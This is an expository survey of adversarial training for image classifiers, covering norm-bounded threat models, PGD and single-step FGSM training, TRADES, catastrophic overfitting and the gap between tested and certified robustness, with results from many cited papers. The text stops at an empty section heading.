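# Adversarial training against norm-bounded attacks, and the theory of why its robustness generalises poorly

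## Norm-bounded attacks and the accuracy that survives them

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their inputs. It fits the network to the worst version of each training example that an attacker could produce within a fixed limit on the size of the change, rather than to the original example as ordinary training does. It is the main practical defence against such attacks, but the resulting networks are far more robust on their training examples than on new ones, and no theory predicts the size of this gap.

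A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, here usually an image stored as a list of $d$ numbers, and returns a label. A neural network computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. A loss function $\ell(f(x),y)$ measures how badly the output fits the correct label $y$. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss on a training set. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set, which contains examples from the same source that were not used in training, to estimate how well the network will do on new data.

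Most of the evidence comes from a few image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $d = 3{,}072$. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. MNIST, the easy case, consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

### Adversarial examples

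A classifier can score well on a test set and still fail on inputs that are almost identical to the test images. An input altered slightly to cause an error is called an adversarial example. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues built such inputs by following the gradient of a classifier's score (the direction in which the score changes fastest) while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They altered a handwritten "3" until the classifier read it as a "7", and got malicious PDF files past a linear detector almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), this was the first demonstration of an optimisation-based attack of this kind, and it came before anyone had found the weakness in deep networks.

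Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found adversarial examples in neural networks and named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013). They made barely visible changes to photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had classified correctly, and AlexNet then labelled them as ostriches. Some altered inputs also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely different images, so the errors were not just quirks of a single training run.

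### Measuring the size of a change

To say that a change is small, one needs a measure of size. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to the $d$ input values. The three usual measures are

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\Big(\sum_i\delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with $\ell_\infty$ norm 0.03, $\ell_2$ norm 1.74 and $\ell_1$ norm 96. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, produces a change with norm 1 under all three. An $\ell_\infty$ limit therefore allows faint changes everywhere but no strong change anywhere, while an $\ell_1$ limit favours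 strong changes in a few places. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) illustrates this with images of worst-case changes, which cover the whole image for large $p$ and shrink to a handful of pixels as $p$ approaches 1.

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make. Here it is a norm ball,

$$\Delta=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\},$$

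where $\epsilon$ is the radius. The usual assumption is that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard with the radii that the field had settled on: 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 in $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for ImageNet. The aim behind these values is that no permitted change should alter the true label.

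That aim limits how large the radius can be. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, leaving no information for a classifier to use. A radius also means little without the scale of the data. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) counts an attack as small only if the ratio of its radius to the typical input size goes to zero as the dimension grows. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 is modest by this kind of comparison. A plain mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length about 28, so the attacker may move it by less than 2% of that.

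### Risk with and without an attacker

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution that examples come from, and let $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ be the training set. The standard risk is the expected loss on a new example, and its empirical version is the average loss on the training set:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\ell(f(x),y),\qquad R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The robust versions put the attacker inside the average. In the notation of Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*,

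$$\tilde R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y),\qquad \tilde R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x_i+\delta),y_i).$$

The robust generalisation gap is the difference $\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)$.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, these quantities can be expressed as accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly, which estimates $1-R(f)$. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every permitted change, which estimates $1-\tilde R(f)$. Since $\delta=0$ is a permitted change, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. With this loss, the gap is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy, and most experimental papers report it in that form.

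Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so in practice people run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The common choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input to increase the loss and moves it back into the norm ball whenever it leaves. An attack can miss a change that would cause a misclassification, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

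### Worst case and random noise

Robust risk is easy to confuse with a much milder quantity, the expected loss when the changes are random:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\ell(f(x+\delta),y).$$

If random noise stays inside the norm ball, the average error it causes cannot exceed the robust risk and is usually far below it. Szegedy and colleagues measured both kinds of error on MNIST. For one small network, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every image. Gaussian noise of size 0.3, about five times larger, caused errors on 5% of them. In a separate comparison, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

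The difference between random noise and adversarial perturbations also matters in training. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) report that an MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples they made for it. They then trained networks on images with random noise added to each pixel, up to the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations. The error on adversarial examples was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, so training with noise made little difference.

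### The linear case

Linear classifiers show where the difference comes from, because for them the worst change has an exact formula. Let the labels be $y=\pm1$ and let the classifier answer with the sign of a score $w\cdot x+b$. Its margin on an example is $y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the answer is right. A change $\delta$ adds $\sum_i y\,w_i\delta_i$ to the margin. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit the attacker can set each $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so the most harmful choice is $\delta_i=-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. That choice costs $\epsilon|w_i|$ at every coordinate, and the costs add:

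$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\epsilon\|w\|_1.$$

Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, and each weight has size 0.01. Then $\|w\|_1=30.72$, and an attacker with $\epsilon=8/255$ can move the score by about 0.96 without changing any pixel value by more than 8 levels in 255. On a real image the shift is slightly smaller, because values already close to black or full brightness can't always move the full 8 levels. If every value instead moves 8 levels in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, or about 0.017. The attack therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as random changes do, a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$.

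Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples. With $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the worst shift is $\epsilon mn$, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs while the largest change to any one input stays fixed. In their explanation, even a linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. Earlier explanations had relied on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Franceschi and colleagues proved a matching result for noise. For a typical linear classifier and any $p>1$, uniform noise from an $\ell_p$ ball must be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of order $\sqrt d$ before it flips the label with a given small probability. They extended the result to classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the data, and it predicted the noise robustness of deep image networks well.

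How much a shift of 0.96 matters depends on the size of the margins, which the formula doesn't give. The effect can be large. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a logistic regression model, which is linear, had 1.6% error when distinguishing MNIST 3s from 7s, and 99% error under attack at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.25.

A Gaussian model gives both accuracies in closed form. Suppose the two classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the inputs scatter around them with Gaussian noise of unit variance. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the error of a linear classifier with $\|w\|_2=1$. For two equally common classes and a threshold at zero, clean accuracy is $\Phi(\mu\cdot w)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and robust accuracy is $\Phi(\mu\cdot w-\epsilon\|w\|_1)$. Let $\mu\cdot w=2$, spread the weight equally over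 3,072 coordinates, and set $\epsilon$ to 8/255 of the noise's standard deviation. Clean accuracy is then 97.7%, but $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is 1.74, so robust accuracy is only about 60%. The class means are 0.036 from zero in each coordinate, and the attacker can shift every coordinate by 0.031, which removes most of the difference between the classes.

### The general rule

For other norms the sum of absolute weights gives way to a different measure of $w$. The dual norm of $w$ is the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over all $\delta$ of norm at most 1. For the $\ell_p$ norms it is again of the same family:

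$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}w\cdot\delta=\epsilon\|w\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

So $\ell_\infty$ pairs with $\ell_1$, and $\ell_2$ pairs with itself. With the same 3,072 weights of size 0.01, an $\ell_2$ attacker of radius 0.5 moves the score by 0.28. An $\ell_1$ attacker of radius 1 moves it by only 0.01, because the best $\ell_1$ attack puts the whole perturbation on the input with the largest weight. Biggio and colleagues saw this with their linear PDF detector. The attack added copies of the keyword with the most useful weight until it reached the maximum count, then moved to the next keyword.

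Two consequences matter for neural networks. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the distance from an input to a linear decision boundary as $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_q$, so a linear classifier is robust at $x$ when its margin is large relative to the dual norm of its weights. For a network there is no single $w$, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays its part, and over a small ball the worst loss is roughly

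$$\ell(f(x),y)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\|_q.$$

The approximation is accurate only to the extent that the loss is nearly linear across the ball. Where the loss curves, a single gradient step can miss the worst perturbation, so attackers take many steps.

### Why norm balls

Researchers use norm balls partly because they are precise. Two groups that report robust accuracy at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10 are measuring accuracy against the same set of changes. Norm balls are also easy to optimise over, because the formula above gives the worst change to a linear score, and returning to an $\ell_\infty$ ball after a step only requires clipping each coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

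Changes at small radii are also nearly invisible, though the justification for this is looser. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that because an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. This argument does not cover a radius of 8/255, which is eight times the storage limit. The justification for radii of that size depends on human perception. Mądry and colleagues chose the $\ell_\infty$ ball as an approximation of visual similarity and called for better ones. How good an approximation it is remains disputed.

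### Robust in training, much less so in testing

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 against PGD at radius 8/255. It reached 87.3% test accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on clean test images, so the gap between its training and test accuracy on clean images was at most about 5 points.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared training and test accuracy throughout adversarial training. Their network learned to classify the entire CIFAR-10 training set correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of its test errors occurred only under attack. On MNIST, the same procedure gave around 90% robust test accuracy with a small gap between training and test, so adversarial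 training does not produce a large gap on every dataset.

According to Xiao and colleagues, methods from 2020 and 2021 reached around 80% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set and 60% on the test set, compared with nearly 100% and 47% for earlier methods. The gap between training and test accuracy fell from over 50 points to about 20, but only about 13 points of that reduction came from higher test accuracy, and the rest came from lower training accuracy.

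## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training tries to lower the robust risk directly. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum, over the network's parameters $\theta$, of the expected worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the network with its parameters held fixed. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs instead of the originals. In practice, training lowers the robust training risk $\tilde R_n$, but it may not lower the robust risk on new data.

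Min-max problems of this kind go back to Abraham Wald's 1939 work in statistics. The objective specifies which changes to an input are permitted, but not which algorithm an attacker uses to find them. If the worst-case loss on an input is low enough, no attack inside the norm ball can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. In practice, training only approximates this objective, because the attack it uses may not find the maximum loss within the ball.

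### One training step

Networks train on small batches of examples, often 128 at a time. For each batch, PGD training under an $\ell_\infty$ limit goes through these steps:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta$, with each coordinate uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at $x+\delta$.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss: $\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y))$.
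4. Project back into the ball by clipping each coordinate of $\delta$ to $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$, and clip $x+\delta$ to the range of valid pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times without touching the weights.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final $x+\delta$, treat $\delta$ as a constant, and update the weights.

The sign in step 3 comes from the formula for the worst $\ell_\infty$ change to a linear score. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the typical CIFAR-10 settings of ten steps of size 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. Ten steps can move a coordinate by up to 20/255, and the ball is 16/255 wide, so a coordinate that starts at one edge can reach the other.

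Mądry and colleagues tested whether ten steps are enough for a function as irregular as a network's loss by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees, so PGD seems to end at one of many maxima of nearly equal height. A much higher maximum could still exist in the ball, but if so, gradient-based searches rarely reach it.

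### The cost

Each attack step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, count 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch for ten-step training, against one of each for ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for an iteration with a ten-step attack at 9 times that of a regular one. The two figures are probably compatible, since an attack step needs no gradient for the weights and so takes less computation than a full training pass.

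Ordinary engineering can save more time than a weaker attack. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) cites 4,966 minutes, or about three and a half days, for the original seven-step training on CIFAR-10. Wong, Rice and Kolter's own seven-step run took 69 minutes using two standard speedups, a cyclic learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic. They used a different network, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Delaying the attack also helps. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with ordinary training and then switches to adversarial training, which cut total computation by 8 to 25% with comparable or better robustness.

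### Why the gradient may be taken at the attacked input

Step 6 treats the perturbation as a constant, but the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Once the weights move, a different $\delta$ may be the worst one, and it isn't obvious that the update lowers the worst-case loss at all. The usual justification is a theorem of Danskin's from optimisation theory. For a single example, write

$$g(\theta,\delta)=\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y),\qquad \phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}g(\theta,\delta),$$

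where $S$ is the norm ball. The theorem needs $S$ to be compact, and it needs the gradient $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$ to exist and to vary continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. Then the rate of change of $\phi$ in any direction $h$ is

$$\phi'(\theta,h)=\sup_{\delta\in\delta^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is exactly one, $\phi$ is differentiable and its gradient is $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$, which is what step 6 computes. The movement of $\delta^*$ drops out because, near a maximum, a small shift in $\delta$ cannot raise the loss to first order.

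Compactness holds, because a norm ball is closed and bounded. The other requirements do not hold for deep networks.

Most image networks are not smooth because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,z)$ and have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks have measure zero, so training should never land on one. That would be convincing for inputs drawn at random, but an attack searches for maxima, which can sit exactly on kinks, as the maximum of $-|z|$ does.

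PGD also finds a local maximum at best, while the theorem assumes a global one. Mądry and colleagues handle this by shrinking $S$ to a region in which the local maximum is the highest point, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. This result is much weaker because the update lowers the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found but could raise it elsewhere in the ball.

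The last difficulty is that more than one perturbation may maximise the loss. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that the negative gradient at any maximiser is a direction in which $\phi$ falls. Their proof shows that $\phi$ rises along the positive gradient, which does not imply that it falls along the negative one. Suppose a network has a single weight $\theta$, and two perturbations produce losses of $1+\theta$ and $1-\theta$, which are equal at $\theta=0$. If the attack returns the perturbation with loss $1+\theta$, the update lowers $\theta$, which raises the other loss and therefore the maximum. The negative gradient lowers $\phi$ only if it lowers the loss at every maximiser.

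Exact ties are presumably rare, but near-ties cause the same problem once the weights move by a finite amount. The experiment with 100,000 starts suggests that near-ties are normal, since many distant maxima had almost the same loss. The case for step 6 is therefore mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial training examples fall steadily throughout training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

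### Noise, weight decay and the linear case

Adversarial training looks similar to two older techniques. Noise augmentation trains on randomly perturbed inputs, and weight decay adds a penalty on large weights. For a linear classifier one can write down all three and compare them. Let $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$ be the margin and let $\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ be the logistic loss. The worst $\ell_\infty$ change lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so the three training losses on an example are

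$$\underbrace{\ell\big(m-\epsilon\|w\|_1\big)}_{\text{adversarial training}},\qquad \underbrace{\ell(m)+\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{6}\,\ell''(m)\,\|w\|_2^2}_{\text{uniform noise, approximately}},\qquad \underbrace{\ell(m)+\lambda\|w\|_2^2}_{\text{weight decay}}.$$

The middle expression comes from averaging a second-order expansion of the loss over independent noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ in each coordinate. The first-order terms cancel, leaving only a small curvature term.

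For the classifier from the previous section, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and $\epsilon=8/255$, an example with margin 2 has a clean loss of 0.13. The worst perturbation raises the loss to 0.30, while noise raises it by about 0.000005 on average. Because noise hardly changes the loss, training with it will hardly change the weights. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that training with noise left an MNIST network almost as vulnerable as before.

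Increasing $\lambda$ strengthens weight decay, and one version penalises $\|w\|_1$ instead of $\|w\|_2^2$. Even that version differs from adversarial training, which subtracts its $\ell_1$ penalty inside the loss. The derivative of the logistic loss therefore scales the penalty's pull on each weight. In the example above, the penalty pulls each weight towards zero with strength $0.72\epsilon$ when the margin is 0, but only $0.017\epsilon$ when the margin is 5 and the classifier already gets the example right with high confidence. The pull from weight decay does not depend on the margin.

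Adversarial training and weight decay also respond differently to the scale of the weights. Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles $m-\epsilon\|w\|_1$. If this is already positive on every training example, doubling the weights lowers every adversarial loss. So adversarial training favours a large margin relative to $\|w\|_1$ and does not penalise large weights as such, whereas weight decay always penalises them. People normally use both for deep networks. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, train adversarially with a weight decay of 0.0005.

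### TRADES

The standard objective trains only on attacked inputs and offers no direct control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, adds such a control. It starts from an exact split of the robust error. An input counts as a robust error if the classifier gets it wrong unperturbed, or gets it right but some permitted change carries it to the decision boundary or across it. The two cases exclude each other, so

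$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary error rate. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to change the prediction. The robust error is the sum of the two. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%, so most of its robust error is boundary error.

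Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so TRADES replaces each part with a smooth substitute. For two classes, with labels $\pm1$ and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the answer, the objective is

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\varphi\big(f(x)\,f(x+\delta)/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $\varphi$ is a decreasing loss, such as the logistic loss with logarithms to base 2, that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative. If some permitted change flips the answer, the product $f(x)f(x+\delta)$ is negative there, and the second term is at least 1. Its average is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues combine this with a known result for the first term to bound the robust error as a whole, and they show that no better bound of this form can hold for all distributions. Their theorem concerns expected losses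 over $\mathcal{D}$ and leaves the finite training set for later work, so it does not bear on the robust generalisation gap.

With more than two classes, the network outputs a probability for each class, and TRADES compares the outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

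The weight $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$. The second term ignores the label, so it penalises any change in the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. At $\beta=0$ this is ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows, stability matters more, and in the limit a network that gives the same output for every input minimises the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues use $\beta=5$.

TRADES seems to risk producing a network that gives the same answer for every image. When Teymourian and colleagues used it to train an 18-layer network on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, every run ended with 18.64% accuracy both on clean images and under every attack, as would happen if the network always predicted one class. Ten-step PGD training on the same data reached 76.6% accuracy on clean images and 48.4% under attack.

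Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of about 57% for TRADES, while earlier defences had reached at most about 47% in the same setting. That advantage mostly disappeared in later comparisons under equal conditions. Teymourian and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test. They measured robust accuracy of 46.5% for TRADES and 46.2% for PGD training. Clean accuracy was 78.5% for TRADES and 79.4% for PGD training.

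### Training with a single step

The cheapest attack takes one step of full length:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014 and also used it for training. It finds the exact maximum of the loss when the loss is linear across the ball of allowed perturbations. Training with it needs two forward and two backward passes per batch, so an epoch (one pass through the training set) takes about as much compute as two epochs of ordinary training.

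For several years researchers thought adversarial training did not work. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at radius 8/255. It correctly classified 95.1% of test images under the FGSM attack, compared with 90.3% of clean images, but none under seven steps of PGD.

Wong and colleagues changed the starting point. They drew a random perturbation inside the ball, took one FGSM step from there and clipped the result. They tested the trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 50-step PGD attack and ten random restarts:

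| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, starting from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven steps (PGD) | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

"Fast is better than free" concluded that single-step training is as effective as PGD training. That holds in comparison with the original PGD-trained network, which had scored 45.8% accuracy under a weaker attack. When PGD training uses the paper's own faster recipe, single-step training scores more than 4 percentage points lower but takes less than a fifth of the time.

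### Catastrophic overfitting

The rows with 0.0% are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Training looks normal at first, then accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost nothing, often within one epoch. Clean accuracy gives little warning of the collapse, and accuracy against the single-step attack often rises sharply. In one extreme case from Teymourian and colleagues, a network trained with FGSM on TinyImageNet had 36.6% accuracy on clean images, 88.2% under FGSM and 0.01% under ten-step PGD. Catastrophic overfitting is distinct from robust overfitting, a slower decline in robust test accuracy that also affects multi-step training.

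Accuracy can be higher under attack than without it because the network has learned to recognise the attack. FGSM at a fixed radius produces a restricted set of perturbations and computes them from the true label, so they can carry information about that label. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of different lengths. It did well on perturbations of 6/255 but badly on those of 2/255. Along the attack direction, the loss rises and then falls before the end of the step, so a full-length step overshoots the harmful region, while a multi-step attack reaches it.

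*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) explains both the collapse and the benefit of a random start in terms of local linearity. A single step is a good attack only if the loss is close to linear over the distance the step covers. A random start shortens that distance. A plain FGSM perturbation has length $\sqrt d\,\epsilon$, because every coordinate moves by the full $\epsilon$. With a uniform random start and a step of $\epsilon$, about half of the coordinates end at the limit and the rest end between zero and the limit, so the root-mean-square length is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 82%, of the full length.

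The same arithmetic fits the table above. A step of 10/255 gives 89% of the full length. A step of 16/255 reaches the limit from any starting point, so its perturbations have full length again, and training collapses. This fit doesn't rule out the explanation Wong and colleagues gave for the same rows, that perturbations always at the limit are too uniform and the network overfits to them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether diversity matters by modifying ten-step PGD training. The modified version reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for the standard one, and they concluded that diversity is not crucial.

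If a random start only shortens the step, it should stop helping when the ball is large or when training goes on long enough for the loss to become more curved. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did find that it fails at larger radii. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70 but didn't prevent it. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained with plain FGSM, without a random start, and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. They argue that the ability to recover is essential, and that a random start helps because it sometimes provides that ability.

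More recent measurements support the link with curvature. Teymourian and colleagues tracked the angle between the input gradients at the starting point and the attacked point. These gradients match if the loss is linear between the two points. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the gradients began to diverge at around batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated at around batch 3,825. The loss therefore became more curved shortly before robustness disappeared, but the measurement doesn't show why.

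The collapse may depend partly on which examples the attack perturbs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, split each batch into four groups by the network's confidence in its predictions and doubled the radius to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training stayed stable with the larger radius on high-confidence examples but could collapse with it on low-confidence examples, most of which the network already misclassified. They interpret this to mean that the network cannot learn these images from their content and relies instead on patterns in the perturbation.

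### Single-step methods in 2026

Most remedies either keep the loss close to linear or adapt the attack's step size to the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion keep it close to linear by penalising gradients that differ at neighbouring points. Their method works in many settings but is slow. In Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), it took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, against 1,996 for plain FGSM training. N-FGSM, a faster method, starts from noise that extends beyond the ball and skips the clipping.

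SORA, a method by Teymourian and colleagues, adapts the attack's step length by comparing the slope of the loss along the attack direction before and after a step of length $\alpha$. If the loss is quadratic along that direction, the best length is $\alpha/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the slope after the step divided by the slope before it. For example, if the step halves the slope, the best length is $2\alpha$. Training already computes both gradients, so the estimate adds little computation. SORA smooths and caps the estimate, then uses it for the next batch, drawing each coordinate's step at random between zero and that length. The length stayed at the cap almost throughout training on CIFAR-10 but kept changing on PathMNIST.

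Their results under AutoAttack at radius 8/255, for one 18-layer architecture, show how much depends on the dataset:

| Training method | Backward passes per batch | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 44.0% | 1.9% |
| NuAT | 2 | 45.9% | 10.4% |
| SORA | 2 | 43.8% | 35.5% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 46.2% | 50.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the better single-step methods come within about 2 points of ten-step training. On PathMNIST, SORA is the only one of the four that stays reasonably robust, but it is still 15 points behind ten-step training. Two-step PGD beats SORA by 5 points there but needs one extra pass. With a wide network on TinyImageNet, SORA reached 14.3% and N-FGSM reached 16.6%. These results come from Teymourian and colleagues, and they contradict the paper's description of SORA as the only fast method that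 matches or surpasses the best in every setting.

Pan and Yao compared over twenty fast methods with the same network, schedule and data. The best single-step method on CIFAR-10 was NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. It scored 50.1% under AutoAttack after 2,937 seconds of training, nearly matching PGD training, which scored 50.5% after 7,027 seconds. Both used weight averaging, in which the network is evaluated with a running average of its weights from training. This alone raised the PGD score by 6 points. But when Teymourian and colleagues trained a different 18-layer network with NuAT on CIFAR-10, it averaged 18.6%, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, and a wide network scored 7.1%.

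Zhao and colleagues report still higher robust accuracy, 60.4% on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step PGD attack, from a single-step method that gives low-confidence examples smaller perturbations. They estimate that it takes about a tenth of the computation of multi-step methods. The other methods in their comparison score about 5 to 7 points lower against AutoAttack than against the PGD attack.

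## Tested robustness and proved robustness

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given input alters the prediction. A search for a proof can fail on an input that is in fact robust, so the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certificate is a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

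Tested robustness can be much higher than proved robustness. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a 7-layer CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD. The network kept 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 8/255, but a verification program given up to ten minutes per image certified none of the first 500 test images. These results are consistent with a true robust accuracy anywhere from about zero to 41.6%.

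Nearly all published robust accuracy figures for adversarial training are upper bounds on the true value, and a weak attack gives a high bound. For several years this made it hard to tell which defences worked.

### Defences that hid the gradient

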